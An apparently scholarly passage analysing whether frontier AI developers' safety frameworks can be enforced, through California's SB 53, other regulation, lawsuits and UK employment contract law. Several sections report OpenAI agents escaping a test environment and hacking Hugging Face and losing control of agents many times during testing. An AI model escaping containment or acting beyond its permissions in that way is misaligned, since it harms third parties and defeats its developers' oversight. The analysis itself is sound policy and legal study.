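The framework must explain how the company sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities, what safeguards it applies, how it uses outside assessors and how it protects unreleased model weights. It must also cover the risks of using models inside the company. When the company releases a new model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments and their results. It must report serious incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or to a suitable authority within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger.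 It must not make materially false or misleading statements about how it follows the framework, with an exception for statements that were reasonable and made in good faith.

SB 53 specifies which subjects a company must address but sets no minimum level of safety. The company decides what to promise, and it can change its promises if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

Only the state's Attorney General can sue for the civil penalty, which is at most $1 million per violation. For the smallest company covered, that maximum is 0.2% of annual revenue. An earlier version of the bill allowed $10 million, according to an analysis for the California Legislature.

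The Act instead protects staff as informants. A developer may not punish a "covered employee" for telling the Attorney General, a federal authority or certain people inside the company about a breach of the Act, or about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. It also may not use a contract to prevent such a report. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to the person who made the report.

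If an employee sues over retaliation and shows that their report contributed to the punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way anyway. The court can order temporary relief while the case continues, and can make the company pay the employee's legal fees if the employee wins.

But the Act defines a "covered employee" as someone responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. That leaves out most engineers, and late amendments also removed contractors. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, criticises this narrowing.

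The criticism is fair about dangers that break no law, but less fair about companies that violate their own frameworks. Section 1102.5 of the California Labor Code, an older statute that SB 53 expressly preserves, protects any employee who reports a violation of any law to the government or within the company. Before 2026, an engineer who reported that the company had ignored its own framework was usually reporting only a breach of company policy. Ignoring the framework now breaks state law, so section 1102.5 protects the engineer whether or not the job includes assessing risk.

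### New York, the EU and OpenAI's undertakings

New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, was amended to follow much the same design as SB 53. Large developers must publish a safety framework, follow it, and report serious incidents within 72 hours. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The Act is due to take effect on 1 January 2027, so the state cannot enforce it yet. Illinois has also enacted a frontier AI law, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

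The European Union took a less direct route. Its AI Act requires companies that offer the most powerful general-purpose models in the EU to assess and reduce serious risks. A code of practice published in July 2025 sets out one way to do this. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to write a safety framework, follow it, and send the European Commission's AI Office a report on each model it covers. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, while Meta refused.

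Signing is voluntary, but the AI Act's duties also bind companies that don't sign, such as Meta. A signatory that ignores the code loses its easiest way of showing that it complies with the Act, and the Commission can then pursue it under the Act. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine such companies up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million, far more than California's maximum.

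OpenAI's nonprofit parent is a Delaware corporation based in California, so the attorneys general of both states had a say in the company's 2025 restructuring. That October, they agreed not to oppose the plan in return for OpenAI's undertakings. The nonprofit kept control of the business, and its safety and security committee kept the power to halt a model's release. On questions of safety and security, the directors of the business must consider only the company's mission, not shareholders' financial interests.

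That last condition addresses the worry about equity more directly than any employment contract could. *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (Shopifreaks, 2026), which summarises a POLITICO report, describes the California agreement as binding. But the agreement binds only one company, and exists only because that company needed the officials' consent. Other developers have had no comparable reason to make such a deal.

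### Enforcement so far

The first public test of SB 53 came within weeks, in February 2026, after a watchdog group accused OpenAI of breaking the Act when it released a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI told Fortune (2026) that it was "confident in our compliance". No penalty appears to have followed, and the group could not bring the penalty case itself.

A more serious episode followed in July, when OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026), the state said the hack did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold.

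The Act's definitions help explain this. A loss of control counts as a critical safety incident if it causes death or bodily injury. Harm from a "catastrophic risk" also counts, but the term covers only risks of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or doing over $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. Otherwise, an incident counts only if the model deceived its developer in a way that materially increased such a risk. Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, told Pho that Newsom should have signed Wiener's broader bill, SB 1047, instead of vetoing it in 2024.

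The reporting threshold does not limit the duty to follow the framework, so the Attorney General, Rob Bonta, could still have sued if OpenAI's tests had broken its own rules. He seems to have relied on older laws instead. His office subpoenaed OpenAI at the end of September (California Attorney General, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026) and sued the company on 16 November.

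*California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the suit relies on California's Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance law. The article mentions no claim under SB 53 or the 2025 agreement. The state alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it had strong safeguards while flouting its own policies, and that it removed protections from models during testing. The state seeks a court order, repayment of money people lost, and penalties of $2,500 per violation. OpenAI replied that it had investigated the incidents openly and strengthened its safeguards, and that the suit singled it out for a problem every major AI lab has found.

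Florida had already sued OpenAI in June under the state's own law on deceptive practices. The Florida Attorney General also wants to hold Sam Altman personally liable. According to tokenfeed, a site that summarises AI news, the complaint alleges that OpenAI spent 1 to 2% of its computing power on safety after promising 20%.

If that account is right, Florida is trying to use an ordinary consumer law to hold a developer to a published safety commitment. The weakness of this method is that such laws are mainly about misleading people. A company that made its promise sincerely and later announced that it had changed its mind would have a much better defence than one that kept quiet about the change.

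### The Public Citizen suit

People outside government have also gone to court. On 12 November 2026, Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco. Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026) reports that the nonprofits want to block further development of the most advanced models. They are suing under California's laws against unfair business practices, and cite warnings by the companies' leaders that the technology could threaten humanity.

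Unlike the Attorney General, private claimants such as the nonprofits can sue under the Unfair Competition Law only if they have lost money or property because of the practice. In 2023 the California Supreme Court made this requirement easier for organisations to meet, holding that one can qualify by diverting staff time to counter a threat to its mission. Private claimants who win can obtain only a court order or the return of money, not penalties.

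The suit also asks for much more than the companies promised, since none of them committed to stop developing advanced models altogether. A narrower suit asking a judge to make one developer follow its published framework would be a closer substitute for an employee's claim. The Unfair Competition Law lets claimants rely on breaches of other statutes. Only the Attorney General can seek SB 53's penalty, but the statute does not expressly bar others from seeking a court order. Whether a court would allow such a claim is an open question.

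### What officials depend on

Defenders of a role for employees can reply that officials know only what somebody tells them. In *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, Hadfield (2026) argues that the people who could answer many questions about AI's risks work inside the companies and must keep what they know confidential. She proposes a national register in which developers would confidentially disclose their models' size, training data, test results and known risks. Business customers would have to check that a model was registered, so the government could halt its use by suspending its registration.

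According to the complaint in California's suit, OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. The state says its subpoenas produced "just a smattering of publicly available information", along with blog posts and redacted messages. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively. If an official with subpoena powers has this much trouble getting information, a researcher who saw the tests is a valuable witness.

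SB 53 partly accepts this dependence. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) explains that the Act trusts companies to design their own safety practices, because they hold much of the expertise, and has government verify their claims. The report says that California still needs to become better able to evaluate models. People who can do that work are scarce. One of the report's writers has since joined the Office of Emergency Services and another Anthropic. According to Hirst and Hossain, Bonta has planned to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists".

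Officials also need the will to act. Winshell reports in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* (2025) that technology industry lobbying weakened SB 53 before it passed. Duball writes in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* that President Trump's new safety framework is self-regulatory, but also notes reports of a Federal Trade Commission investigation into OpenAI and other developers. California officials seem willing to act at the moment. Attorney General Bonta is backing a new bill to slow AI development, according to CBS News' *California AG, state senator, introduce bill to strengthen AI guardrails* (2026). But the attorney general is elected, and the next one may have other priorities.

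The public also cannot easily tell whether officials are acting on what they learn. SB 53 exempts staff reports and incident reports from California's public records law. The state must publish anonymised summaries every year, but only from January 2027.

### What a contract term would add to a statute

SB 53 describes its duties as cumulative with those under other laws and does not limit existing remedies, so a developer could be answerable to both the Attorney General and an employee with a suitable contract.

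In California, the contract would add less than it seems to. One of the most useful terms a union could win is a right to refuse work on a release that breaks the framework. But section 1102.5 already forbids employers to punish employees for refusing to take part in an activity that would violate a state statute. Breaking the framework now violates SB 53, so a Californian engineer arguably has that right already. Until the company rewrites its promises, SB 53 makes them something like the legal minimum in *Malone*, below which the crew could refuse to fly.

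A contract would still give the employee a claim that does not depend on the Attorney General's priorities. It could also cover promises the Act leaves out, such as a promise about risks too small to count as catastrophic or a promise not to work on weapons. SB 53 does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with the federal government, which could matter for the military work that DeepMind's staff object to.

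Contract terms would probably add most to existing law in London. Britain has no close equivalent of SB 53, and a researcher there could not count on the protections in California's Labor Code. California law requires Google to follow its published framework, but a DeepMind employee in London who reported a breach would have to rely mainly on UK whistleblowing law.

However, adding a second enforcer could lead developers to promise less. SB 53 already gives them a reason to write cautious frameworks, since a company can be penalised for breaking a promise it was free not to make. If thousands of employees could also sue over the same document, a developer's lawyers would have a stronger reason to remove every firm commitment from it. Letting employees enforce only a few specific promises, set out in a separate contract clause, would carry less of that risk than letting them enforce the whole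 framework.

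## Whether the commitments are definite enough, and whether developers may rewrite them

Developers' current safety frameworks are full of conditions, and the companies revise them often. Even if an employee showed that a framework was part of their employment contract, they would still have to identify a commitment definite enough for a court to enforce, and that commitment would have to remain binding after the next revision.

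Such a sentence has to pass three tests. The company must have promised something, not just described a plan or a hope. The promise must be certain enough for a judge to tell whether the company broke it. And it must concern the individual employee. The claimants in *Malone* and *Kaur* lost because the courts thought the promises they relied on were too collective or aspirational.

The requirement of certainty is less of an obstacle than it might seem. English courts won't enforce words with no ascertainable meaning, but they try hard to find one, and they regularly enforce duties to act "reasonably". The rationality requirement that *Horkulak* applied to a discretionary bonus also covers decisions that a contract leaves to the employer's opinion. In *Braganza v BP Shipping* (2015), a ship's engineer disappeared from an oil tanker, and his contract denied his family a death benefit if, in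 the employer's opinion, his own wilful act had caused his death. The employer concluded that he had killed himself. The UK Supreme Court ruled three to two for his widow because the employer had not reached that opinion rationally on the evidence.

### Promises, plans and assessments

In version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, Anthropic calls the policy "our voluntary framework". That label would not defeat a claim by itself, because an employer can bind itself by a promise it was free not to make, as Fosroc did in its handbook. The bigger difficulty is that Anthropic separates its own plans from its more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry, and writes that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It also publishes a roadmap of safety goals, which it describes as "not hard commitments".

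Some of Anthropic's own plans are firmer. For example, for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons, the company "will maintain or improve on" its existing protections, which include filters that block dangerous requests. The specifics may change, but the replacements must be at least as robust. A court could apply this standard, because the existing protections provide a baseline. Anthropic would point to a footnote that describes that part of the document as an overview of commitments made elsewhere, but the footnote does call them commitments.

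The main promise in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is also worded firmly. OpenAI "won't deploy" very capable models until it has built safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, which it defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. But OpenAI decides what is sufficient, and its leadership can reject the recommendations of its internal Safety Advisory Group. An employee therefore could not prove a breach just by showing that the group had thought the safeguards inadequate.

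Google DeepMind leaves itself the most discretion. Its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1, is "a set of protocols that aims to address" severe risks. The company may release a model that has reached a dangerous level of capability if "we assess that" the safeguards have reduced the remaining risk to an acceptable level. The framework recommends a level of security for the model's weights, but the company may go ahead with less if it judges that adequate. The company acknowledges that its assessments will often be partly subjective. An outside review, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, considers the update an improvement overall but criticises its reliance on internal judgement. Under *Braganza*, a court could ask whether the company had made its assessment rationally, but could not substitute its own.

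All three companies also let their rivals' conduct affect what they have to do. Anthropic promises to delay development "as needed" if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a comparable model, or strong evidence that every relevant competitor has contained the risk. DeepMind considers the capabilities and safeguards of other public models. OpenAI may relax its safeguards if it can rigorously confirm that a rival has released a similarly dangerous system without comparable safeguards.

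Such conditions have a reasonable safety argument behind them, since a careful developer that stops alone may let a careless one take the lead. But they make a contract claim much harder. To enforce Anthropic's promise to delay, an employee would need evidence about other companies' unreleased models and would have to show what Anthropic knew about them. OpenAI's condition is the easiest for an employee to use, because OpenAI cannot rely on the exception unless it publicly acknowledges that it is relaxing its safeguards and keeps them more protective than the rival's.

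A contract that mentions only "the company's safety framework" may also leave it unclear which document it refers to, because some developers publish more than one. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to explain how it meets legal requirements in California and the EU, while keeping the Preparedness Framework for practices that go beyond the law. Anthropic likewise deals with SB 53 in separate compliance documents. California's legal duty to follow a published framework may apply to the compliance document rather than to the more ambitious voluntary one.

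### OpenAI's rule to "halt further development"

The most direct instruction in any of the three frameworks is OpenAI's rule that, when a model reaches the "Critical" level of capability, it must "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard. In cybersecurity, for example, a model can reach that level by finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. OpenAI first had to apply this rule in August 2026.

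On 7 August OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, an upcoming model (*Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026)). It had been slowing model development since July, when another unreleased model broke into Hugging Face. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), it paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. On 18 August its largest planned training run and much of the work on Astra were still on hold, but some Astra training continued under stricter controls.

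OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August. Four days later it rated Astra Critical, the first model to receive that rating, and announced in the same post that the safeguards were good enough for release (OpenAI, *Path to Astra*, 2026). It said it had delayed "parts of" Astra's development.

Suppose the rule had been a term of an OpenAI engineer's contract, and managers had told the engineer to keep training Astra in mid-August. The engineer could argue that "halt" means stop and that OpenAI had not stopped, but OpenAI would probably win. It could answer that it had not yet decided that Astra was Critical, which the framework makes a "holistic judgment" for the company, and that it had specified the safeguards by the time it did decide. The engineer could reply that the framework also requires extra safeguards for models "forecasted to reach" the Critical level, but that sentence does not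 require a halt.

The rule still seems to have influenced the company's conduct without any employee having to sue. OpenAI slowed valuable work and now requires monitoring that uses roughly 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models. But *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company had not been monitoring the model that escaped, because it had underestimated what the model could do. A rule that applies only once the company recognises the danger gives little protection against that kind of mistake, whether or not the rule is in a contract.

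### Five commitments and the three tests

OpenAI made its best-known numerical promise in July 2023, when it set up a "superalignment" team to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. It said it was dedicating "20% of the compute we've secured to date" to the problem over four years. Less than a year later the team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left and OpenAI disbanded the team. Leike wrote that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". Press reports at the time, citing people familiar with the team, said it never received the promised share.

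This pledge is less certain than the number makes it look. If OpenAI had secured 100 units of computing power by July 2023 and secured another 1,000 over the next four years (invented figures), the pledge would cover 20 of the first 100 units, which is 1.8% of the total. So Florida's reported allegation that OpenAI spent only 1 to 2% of its computing power on safety, even if true, would not prove that OpenAI broke the pledge as written. A court could settle the question using the company's internal records, but it would first have to decide what counted as "secured".

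The pledge arguably concerned the team's researchers, who could not do their jobs without computing power. The announcement also invited applications, and a recruit might have relied on the pledge more than on anything in the formal contract. But a departmental budget is very different from an individual's pay or duties, and a court would probably treat it as a decision about how to run the business.

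The Seoul commitment "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" when its risks exceed the company's thresholds is clearly worded as a promise, though the document calls its commitments voluntary. Its certainty depends on the threshold each company chooses. If a company set its threshold as a yearly probability of a disaster killing a thousand people, a court could hear experts on whether a model exceeded it. If the threshold is whatever the company considers acceptable, the promise is close to circular. The signatories also said that their approaches might evolve and that they would explain any changes publicly.

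Since its 2026 rewrite, Anthropic's policy has contained no unconditional promise to stop. The company writes that it "would strongly consider pausing" in cases its specific commitments don't cover. This is hard to reconcile with the Seoul wording unless the rewrite counts as one of the permitted changes of approach.

Anthropic's promise about staff who report breaches of its policy is much simpler: "we will protect reporters from retaliation." Employment lawyers often argue about retaliation, so a court would have no trouble recognising a dismissal or a demotion. Anthropic also has a more detailed policy on this promise. According to AIWI, an organisation that supports AI whistleblowers, an earlier version was "specifically written for Anthropic employees and Board members". Anthropic issued the updated version to its staff in February 2026 and published it the following month (Anthropic,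 2026). Because the policy is addressed to staff, it is much more like the handbook in *Keeley* than a document written for governments.

AIWI points out that the policy covers only reports about breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy. UK whistleblowing law would already protect some of those reports. The promise would be most useful as a contract term when an employee reported that the company had skipped one of its own procedures without breaking the law or putting anyone in obvious danger.

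Google made its weapons pledge in June 2018, after thousands of employees protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used Google's AI to analyse drone footage. It said it would not design or deploy AI for weapons or other technologies "whose principal purpose or implementation is to cause or directly facilitate injury to people". Its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, called the principles "concrete standards", which makes them hard to dismiss as aspirations. A court could easily apply the wording to a guided missile, but would have more trouble with general cloud services sold to an army.

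Google made the pledge largely in response to its staff, but did not negotiate it with them, and the pledge concerned what the company would sell. An engineer assigned to build a weapon would have had the best argument for relying on it.

The table assumes that each sentence is in a document that the employee's contract incorporates in general terms.

| Commitment | Is it a promise? | Is it certain? | Does it concern the individual employee? | Likely to bind? |
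|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's 20% of compute | Probably | Partly; the share is fixed, but the amount it applies to is not public | Only the alignment team, as a budget | Unlikely |
| OpenAI's halt at the Critical level | Yes | Weakly; OpenAI decides when the level is reached and what safeguards are enough | Only staff told to keep working | Unlikely |
| The Seoul promise | Yes | Only as certain as the company's own threshold | No | Unlikely |
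| Anthropic's promise not to retaliate | Yes | Yes | Yes | Likely |
| Google's weapons pledge | Yes, until 2025 | Mostly | Only staff assigned to such work | Unlikely without an express clause |

In this small sample, the promise most likely to bind is the one to protect whistleblowers, which does the least to prevent a catastrophe directly. A company could keep it fully and still release a dangerous model. Companies can probably make this promise in definite words because protecting a few employees costs little and is entirely under their control. Stopping a major model could cost billions, and nobody knows in advance what the evidence of danger will look like, so companies keep that decision for themselves.

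The pattern has exceptions. Anthropic's commitment to maintain or improve its protections against biological and chemical weapons is fairly definite, concerns one of the gravest risks, and would probably fail only the third test. The promise not to retaliate helps indirectly, because officials rely on what staff tell them.

### How the companies changed their promises

Anthropic has published nine versions of its policy since September 2023, five of them between February and July 2026. Google DeepMind has published four versions of its framework since May 2024, according to *The Frontier Safety Framework*. OpenAI replaced its 2023 framework in April 2025, and Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that it was rewriting the replacement in August 2026. OpenAI wrote in 2025 that it expected to update the document before any model reached the Critical level,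 but it was still working on the update when the model Astra reached that level.

Some changes followed directly from a company's failure to keep a definite promise. Anthropic's first policy required it to test its models for dangerous capabilities every three months. In October 2024, Anthropic admitted that it had completed its latest tests three days late, along with a few other lapses, all of which it considered minimal risks. It then extended the interval to six months, explaining that the old deadline encouraged rushed work and that its policies needed more flexibility. That explanation may well be right, but the change loosened the kind of term an employee could have enforced.

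Developers have also changed rules shortly before they would have applied. On 14 May 2025, Anthropic excluded sophisticated insiders from the attackers that its next level of security had to withstand. It began applying that level eight days later. Anthropic's stated reason, in its changelog, was that the dangers in question did not depend much on a few employees stealing a model.

The largest change came on 24 February 2026, when Anthropic rewrote its policy. The previous version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), began by describing itself as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the original policy committed the company to pause if it could not put the required safeguards in place before reaching the next level. The rewritten policy replaced this commitment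 with the division between Anthropic's plans and its recommendations for the industry.

Anthropic argues that the old policy ignored what other developers would do. It says that if it paused and they did not, the least careful companies would set the pace and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research. It accepts that this situation "has not yet arisen". The new version added duties, including detailed risk reports every three to six months and outside review of some of them. The rewrite was therefore not simply a retreat, but Anthropic released itself from its most important promise before that promise had become too hard to keep, which is what parties usually put a promise in a contract to prevent.

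OpenAI's change in April 2025 was less dramatic. It had said that it would not release a model presenting more than a "medium risk" (Fortune, 2025). The new framework dropped the "low" and "medium" levels, which OpenAI said had played no operational part in its work. It also allowed the release of more capable models with sufficient safeguards. Experts disagreed about whether this was an improvement. The old rule had also depended on OpenAI's own scoring of its models.

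Google removed its weapons pledge on 4 February 2025, when it replaced its 2018 principles with broader ones about human oversight and respect for international law. In a post explaining the change, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior Google executive, referred to global competition for AI leadership and argued that democracies should lead AI development. The change set off the union campaign at DeepMind in London.

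A smaller revision is in some ways a better test of contract law, because it changed a promise about employees. Until July 2026, Anthropic's policy gave all staff with ordinary security clearance access to unredacted risk reports. Version 3.4 guarantees that access only to a group of at least 200 employees, while the others get reports with minimal redactions. The company attributed the change to its growth and the sensitivity of the information. An employee who lost access could identify the promise, the change and its effect on them, whereas most people could not have identified all three after the February rewrite.

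### When an employer can change a term alone

The basic rule favours employees, because changing the terms of an existing contract (a "variation") normally needs both sides' agreement. If an employer imposes a pay cut, employees who object can keep working and sue for the difference, as the House of Lords confirmed in Rigby v Ferodo in 1987.

In Robertson v British Gas, decided in the early 1980s, the Court of Appeal applied this rule to a collectively agreed term. British Gas had told its meter readers in their letters of appointment that an incentive bonus scheme would apply to their work. The details came from a collective agreement that the company and the union could not legally enforce against each other. British Gas gave notice to end the scheme and stopped paying the bonus. The court held that the employees could still claim it, because the bonus had become a term of their own contracts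 and the employer could not remove it by ending its agreement with the union.

British Gas relied on a later written statement that referred to collective agreements in force "from time to time". This argument failed because the letters of appointment took priority. In any case, as Lord Justice Kerr explained, individual contracts would change only when the union and the employer both agreed, so neither could rewrite the bonus scheme alone.

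A clause that imports a developer's safety framework "from time to time in force" would work very differently, because the developer is the framework's only author. A Scottish case, Cadoux v Central Regional Council (1986), shows the danger. A council employee's contract incorporated nationally agreed conditions, supplemented by the council's own rules, as amended from time to time. Under its own rules the council provided free life assurance, which it later withdrew. The Court of Session held that the council was entitled to do this because it could change its own rules without anyone's consent.

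*Wandsworth London Borough Council v D'Silva* (1998) also suggests that developers may rewrite most safety promises. The council wanted to change its code of practice on sickness absence so that managers would review absences sooner. The Court of Appeal allowed this because the relevant part of the code was guidance, not a contract term. *Sparks*, the later case on absence triggers, had a different outcome because the wording at issue was different.

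Lord Woolf also considered what would have happened if the code had been contractual. He said an employer can reserve a power to change terms without employees' agreement, but only in clear language. He thought a court would more readily accept such a power over procedures the employer had to follow than over rights the code gave employees, such as rights of appeal. Most of a safety framework consists of procedures for the company to follow, so these remarks would tend to help the developer. A promise not to retaliate, the term most likely to bind, looks more like a right of appeal, so a developer would find it the hardest to revise.

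The law is less settled on how clear the language must be. In Bateman v Asda (2010), the supermarket's handbook reserved a right to "review, revise, amend or replace" its contents. The Employment Appeal Tribunal held that this let Asda move staff onto a new pay structure without their consent. But a few years later, in Norman v National Audit Office, the same tribunal considered a statement that terms were "subject to amendment" and that staff would be notified of changes. It held that this did not let the employer cut leave and sick pay, because the wording described how employees would be notified of changes but did not clearly give the employer power to make them without agreement.

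The three safety frameworks fall somewhere between these cases. Google DeepMind writes that "we may change our approach over time" and expects the document to "evolve substantially". Anthropic calls its policy "a living document" that it will continually update. An employee could argue, relying on *Norman*, that these are remarks to the public about research and not a power to alter contracts. The developer would reply that an employee who wants the benefit of the document must also accept its statements that it will change. The developer's argument seems stronger, especially if the employment contract also uses the words "from time to time".

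Even then, the company's power to change the policy would have limits. Under Anthropic's policy, any change must be proposed by the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy. The board must then approve it after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps to oversee the company, and Anthropic must publish the new version by the date it takes effect. If the policy were part of a contract, an employee could argue that a change made without these steps was ineffective. A clause like the one in *Malone*, which allowed only "reasonable changes", would also let a court examine the company's reasons. A change would normally apply only to the future, so extending a deadline in October would not excuse a test that was already overdue in August.

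### Whether contract law would have prevented the rewrites

Contract law would not have stopped Google from dropping its weapons pledge, because the pledge does not appear to have been in anyone's contract. It probably would not have stopped Anthropic from rewriting its policy either, even if every employee's contract had incorporated the policy as amended from time to time. The policy included a procedure for amending it, and the company used that procedure.

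The result would have been different if a contract had named a particular version. Suppose an engineer had joined Anthropic's London office in January 2026 with a clause promising that the company would comply with "version 2.2, effective 14 May 2025". Publishing version 3.0 in February would not have changed that clause, just as ending the bonus scheme did not change Robertson's contract. The engineer would still have had to show that the promise was certain and was made to them individually, but the company could not have argued that version 3.0 had replaced it.

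Anthropic might have argued that the engineer accepted the new version by staying at work. Courts are cautious about this argument when a change has no immediate practical effect. In Jones v Associated Tunnelling (1981), the Employment Appeal Tribunal said that it would be unrealistic to expect an employee to risk a confrontation by objecting to a new written term that did not yet affect them. The revised rule was about models that didn't exist yet, so it had little immediate effect on the engineer's work.

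But fixing the version would keep a framework's mistakes in the contract and leave out later revisions, some of which are stricter. An employee with a clause tied to version 2.2 could not demand the risk reports introduced in version 3.0. Anthropic would also have staff with different versions in their contracts, although it can follow only one release policy at a time. A better clause would let the company add or strengthen safeguards but require consent to weaken them. Employees and the company would still dispute which changes weakened safeguards, since companies often describe a looser rule as a more accurate one.

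The company could also offer each employee a bonus for agreeing to the new policy, and put only the new policy in the contracts of people it hired afterwards. If the company were growing quickly, employees with the old clause would soon be a minority. A few of them might refuse any offer, and the company would then have to decide whether to dismiss them.

### The Employment Rights Act 2025

Employers sometimes dismiss staff who refuse a change and offer to rehire them, or hire somebody else, on the new terms. The Employment Rights Act 2025 will restrict this practice, known as "fire and rehire", when its new rules take effect. The government has moved the planned start date from October 2026 to January 2027.

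From then on, it will be automatically unfair to dismiss an employee for refusing a "restricted variation", unless the employer was in serious financial difficulty and could not reasonably have avoided the change. Restricted variations are mainly changes to pay, pensions, working hours, certain shift patterns and time off. They also include attempts to add a clause letting the employer change those terms later without consent. They do not include changes to a promise about when the company may release a model.

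The Bill that the government introduced in October 2024 would have gone further by making dismissal for refusing almost any contract change automatically unfair, subject to a similar exception for employers in financial trouble. An employee who refused to give up a safety clause would have had the same protection as one who refused a pay cut. The government narrowed the rule in July 2025, after employers complained that it would prevent even minor changes.

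An employee dismissed for refusing to give up a safety clause could still claim ordinary unfair dismissal. Under the Act, a tribunal will have to consider why the employer wanted the change, whether it consulted the employee and any union, and what it offered in return. A developer that had consulted properly and offered generous compensation would have a reasonable defence, especially if its rivals had already dropped similar safeguards.

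The wording of the clause could also matter. If an employee has a contractual right to full pay while refusing to work on an untested model, removing that right would arguably reduce an entitlement to pay, which is a restricted variation. The company's promise not to release the model would not have this protection, even if it were in the same contract.

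## What an employee could obtain if a commitment were a contract term

Suppose a researcher in a frontier developer's London office has an employment contract in which the company promises not to release any model above a certain level of capability until it has installed a filter that blocks requests for help with biological weapons. The company then releases such a model without the filter, and a judge accepts that the promise is a term of her contract and that the company has broken it.

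An employee would probably receive only token damages and would find it hard to get the model withdrawn. The term would be more useful to her if she had refused to work on the release, or had reported it and lost her job as a result.

### Damages and declarations

A court awards damages to put the claimant in the position she would have been in if the other side had kept its promise. The researcher earns the same salary for the same hours with or without the filter, so she has no financial loss to prove. She would get nominal damages, which is what the trial judge in *Malone* would have awarded. The workers in *Nexus* could claim a definite sum because their dispute was about pay.

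Any harm from the release would fall mostly on other people, and the employee could not normally recover damages for their losses or for her own distress. In Addis v Gramophone (1909), the House of Lords refused to compensate an employee for the harsh way his employer had dismissed him, and English courts still follow that decision.

Courts very occasionally make a party that broke a contract hand over its profits. The House of Lords did this in 2000 to George Blake, a British intelligence officer who had spied for the Soviet Union and later published his memoirs in breach of a promise of secrecy. But the judges reserved the remedy for exceptional cases, and a court seems unlikely to award one employee the profits from an AI model. A clause fixing a sum that the company must pay if it breaks the promise would be a better financial deterrent. A court would enforce the clause unless the sum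 was out of all proportion to the employee's legitimate interest in having the promise kept.

The researcher could also ask the court for a declaration, a formal statement of the parties' rights. A declaration would not order the company to do anything, but a developer that wants governments and large customers to trust it would find it awkward to keep selling a model after a High Court judge had ruled that the release broke its promise. If the dispute was about what the promise meant, she could ask for a declaration before the release. A court might refuse if the company had since installed the filter and a ruling would no longer make any practical difference.

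### When a court will order the company to keep its promise

A judge has discretion over whether to grant an injunction. The leading recent employment decision is the UK Supreme Court's *Tesco Stores Ltd v Union of Shop, Distributive and Allied Workers* (2024). In 2007 Tesco was reorganising its distribution centres and wanted existing staff to move to other sites. It agreed with their union, USDAW, that those who moved would receive an extra payment called "retained pay" as "a permanent feature" of their contracts. In 2021 Tesco told staff that if they did not agree to give up the payment, it would dismiss them and offer to rehire them without it.

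The contracts let Tesco dismiss employees on notice without giving a reason. The court held that an unwritten term prevented Tesco from using this power to escape its promise of permanent pay, because the promise would otherwise have been worth little. Tesco could still dismiss employees for any other reason.

The judges then had to overcome two general rules. Courts do not normally order an employer to keep employing someone, and they do not order anyone to perform a contract if damages would be an adequate remedy. Tesco's offer to rehire the workers showed that it still had confidence in them, which justified an exception to the first rule. Damages were inadequate because a court would have had to guess how long each person would otherwise have stayed and what other work they might find, and because damages could not have compensated them for losing a job they liked.

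The decision was a considerable step. According to the full judgment, a Court of Appeal judge knew of no earlier final injunction that indefinitely stopped a private employer from dismissing someone. The UK Supreme Court called the case "unusual".

In some ways the researcher's request is less difficult. She wants the company to hold back a product, not to keep employing her, so the rule about employment contracts should matter less. It also helps that her damages would be nominal. The judges in *Tesco* cited *Beswick v Beswick*, a 1960s case in which a coal merchant transferred his business to his nephew, who promised in return to make weekly payments to the merchant's widow after the merchant died. When the nephew stopped paying, the merchant's estate had lost almost nothing, so the House of Lords ordered the nephew to pay the widow. A safety promise to an employee is likewise made mainly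 for the benefit of others.

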